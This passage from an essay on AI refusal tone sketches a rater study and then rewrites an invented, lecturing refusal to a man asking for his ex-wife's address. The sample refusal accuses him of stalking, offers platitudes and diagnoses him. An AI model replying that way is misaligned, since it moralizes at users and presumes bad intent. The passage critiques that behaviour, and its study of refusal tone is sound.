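Human raters are needed for the other groups too, and what the developer asks them matters. The reviewers in Yuan and colleagues' study compared replies for helpfulness and for the balance between helpfulness and safety. A test of tone could use the same design but ask, for example, which reply would make the user feel more judged. Some raters should answer about requests they made themselves, because a reproach sounds milder when it's aimed at somebody else. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error on the winning share is about plus or minus 5 percentage points, so a 60–40 result would show a clear preference.

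### A refusal rewritten

The findings can be applied to a single reply. A man asks an assistant, "How can I find out my ex-wife's new address?" Many developers would want it to decline, because it can't protect someone's privacy while helping strangers locate them. Here is an invented refusal that lectures:

> "I'm sorry, but I can't help you track down your ex-wife. Stalking is a crime and a violation of her privacy. Everyone deserves to feel safe at home. If you're struggling to let go, please consider speaking to a therapist. The healthy thing to do is to respect her decision and move on."

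1. *Remove the accusation.* The man may need to send divorce papers or forward a letter from the bank, and nothing in his question suggests stalking. As with the locked phone, an accusation would probably be unfair to most people who ask. "Track down your ex-wife" becomes "find her address", and the sentence about stalking goes.
2. *Remove the platitude.* "Everyone deserves to feel safe at home" is what Li and colleagues call a statement of principle, and it tells him nothing. Kim and Kim's results suggest that such generic remarks also make poor training material.
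3. *Remove the diagnosis.* He hasn't said that he is struggling. Li and colleagues would say that the reply pathologizes him.
4. *Remove the advice about his life.* "The healthy thing to do" ranks his supposed plan below the assistant's. Cox and colleagues' participants reacted better to polite suggestions than to being told what to do.
5. *Add a reason.* What remains is "I'm sorry, but I can't help you find her address," a bare refusal. Zheng and colleagues' participants preferred refusals that gave a reason. An honest reason that doesn't blame him is that the assistant can't tell whether she wants him to have the address.
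6. *Add help that he can use.* Participants in Wester and colleagues' study generally liked denials that suggested something else. The suggestion should fit an innocent purpose, as GPT-5's did when it addressed the user as a professional planning a firework display.
7. *Leave out extra warmth.* "I know how painful this must be" would be another guess about his feelings, and Ibrahim and colleagues' results are a reason not to train for such lines across the board. The apology can stay or go.

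The finished reply is less than three quarters as long as the original:

> "I'm sorry, but I can't help you find her address, because I can't tell whether she wants you to have it. If you need to send her legal papers, a solicitor may be able to get them to her."

If he answers that she moved to get away from him, the assistant has new evidence. It can then say, "I won't help you find her, because she moved to get away from you." The assistant is firmer here than in its first reply, but it still doesn't call him a stalker.
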